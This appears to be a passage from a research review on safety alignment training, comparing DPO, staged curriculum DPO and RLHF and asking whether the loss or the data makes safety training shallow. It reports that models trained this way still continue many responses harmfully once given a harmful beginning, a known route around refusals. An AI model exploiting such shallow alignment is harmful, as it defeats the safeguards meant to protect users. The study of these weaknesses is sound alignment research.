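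Safety training can also fit its preference pairs well without generalising. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much seeing the request reduced a model's uncertainty about each response in a pair. They then split 20,000 pairs into a balanced half, where this reduction was similar for both responses, and an unbalanced half, where it was not. DPO produced larger margins on the unbalanced half, but the resulting models were less safe. The differences in safety were modest. For Mistral-7B, they were 1.28% on one benchmark and 4% on another. Their remedy gives less weight to the response that the model links more strongly to the request, but all the tokens in a response still share one coefficient.

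Larger margins accompanied better safety in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), so the margin alone is a poor guide to safety. The study kept the DPO loss but presented the pairs in three stages, from easy to hard, and replaced the reference model with the current policy after each stage. It compared this method with standard DPO on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose built-in refusals had been removed. On unfamiliar harmful requests, the average share of harmful responses was 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the staged version, whose margins were about 2.5 times as large.

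Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. They describe this as deeper alignment, but the total reduction over the response also grew about threefold. The staged version therefore seems to have strengthened the effect at every position without shifting it towards later ones. Each new reference model resets the margin to zero, which restores DPO's full coefficient and lets the policy move further. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether the order of the pairs also helped.

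### Whether the loss or the data makes training shallow

A loss on whole responses can fall substantially when only a few tokens change. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.01 to 0.90 and lowers that of the harmful response's first token from 0.50 to 0.0005. At β = 0.1, these two changes give a margin of 1.14 and reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.28, even if every later token keeps its original probability. The coefficient that scales every token's gradient also falls from 0.05 to 0.024, which weakens the training signal for the later tokens. A sequence-level objective therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour throughout a response.

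Reinforcement learning can have a similar weakness. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end of a response and the value model is inaccurate, most tokens get advantages with the same sign. A few tokens that strongly influence the reward model can then dominate training. The paper does not show that these are the opening tokens.

However, these findings may be due to the training data rather than to whole-response losses. The models learned safety mostly from refusals, which are often short and formulaic and differ from harmful answers from the first words. Such data could produce shallow training under almost any loss. Supervised fine-tuning has a separate target for every token, yet by the arguments above it has the same problem. When Qi and colleagues added refusals that follow a harmful beginning, the same fine-tuning loss produced much deeper effects.

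Kumar and colleagues' measurements are also evidence against a simple link between whole-response losses and shallow training. A reduction of 3.3 in log-probability makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even standard DPO had a large effect well beyond the opening. This was not enough for safety, as the same models still continued between 34% and 60% of responses harmfully when the beginning was harmful. Making one harmful wording less likely does not ensure that the model returns to a refusal, because another harmful wording can become more likely instead.

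Faulty labels add to the uncertainty about the data. A GPT-4o-mini judge classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in Anthropic-HH as safe. Kumar and colleagues trained only on pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Many comparisons of token-level methods, including the TIS-DPO experiments, used these two datasets, so a token-weighting method may have fitted some faulty labels closely.

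The results on refusals may not carry over to detoxification, where an insult can appear anywhere in a reply. If two replies to the neighbour share their first two sentences, changing the probability the model gives those sentences cannot reduce the DPO loss. But neither DPO nor a token-level method would learn from these pairs how to recover after an insult, unless some of the preferred replies contained an insult followed by a better continuation.
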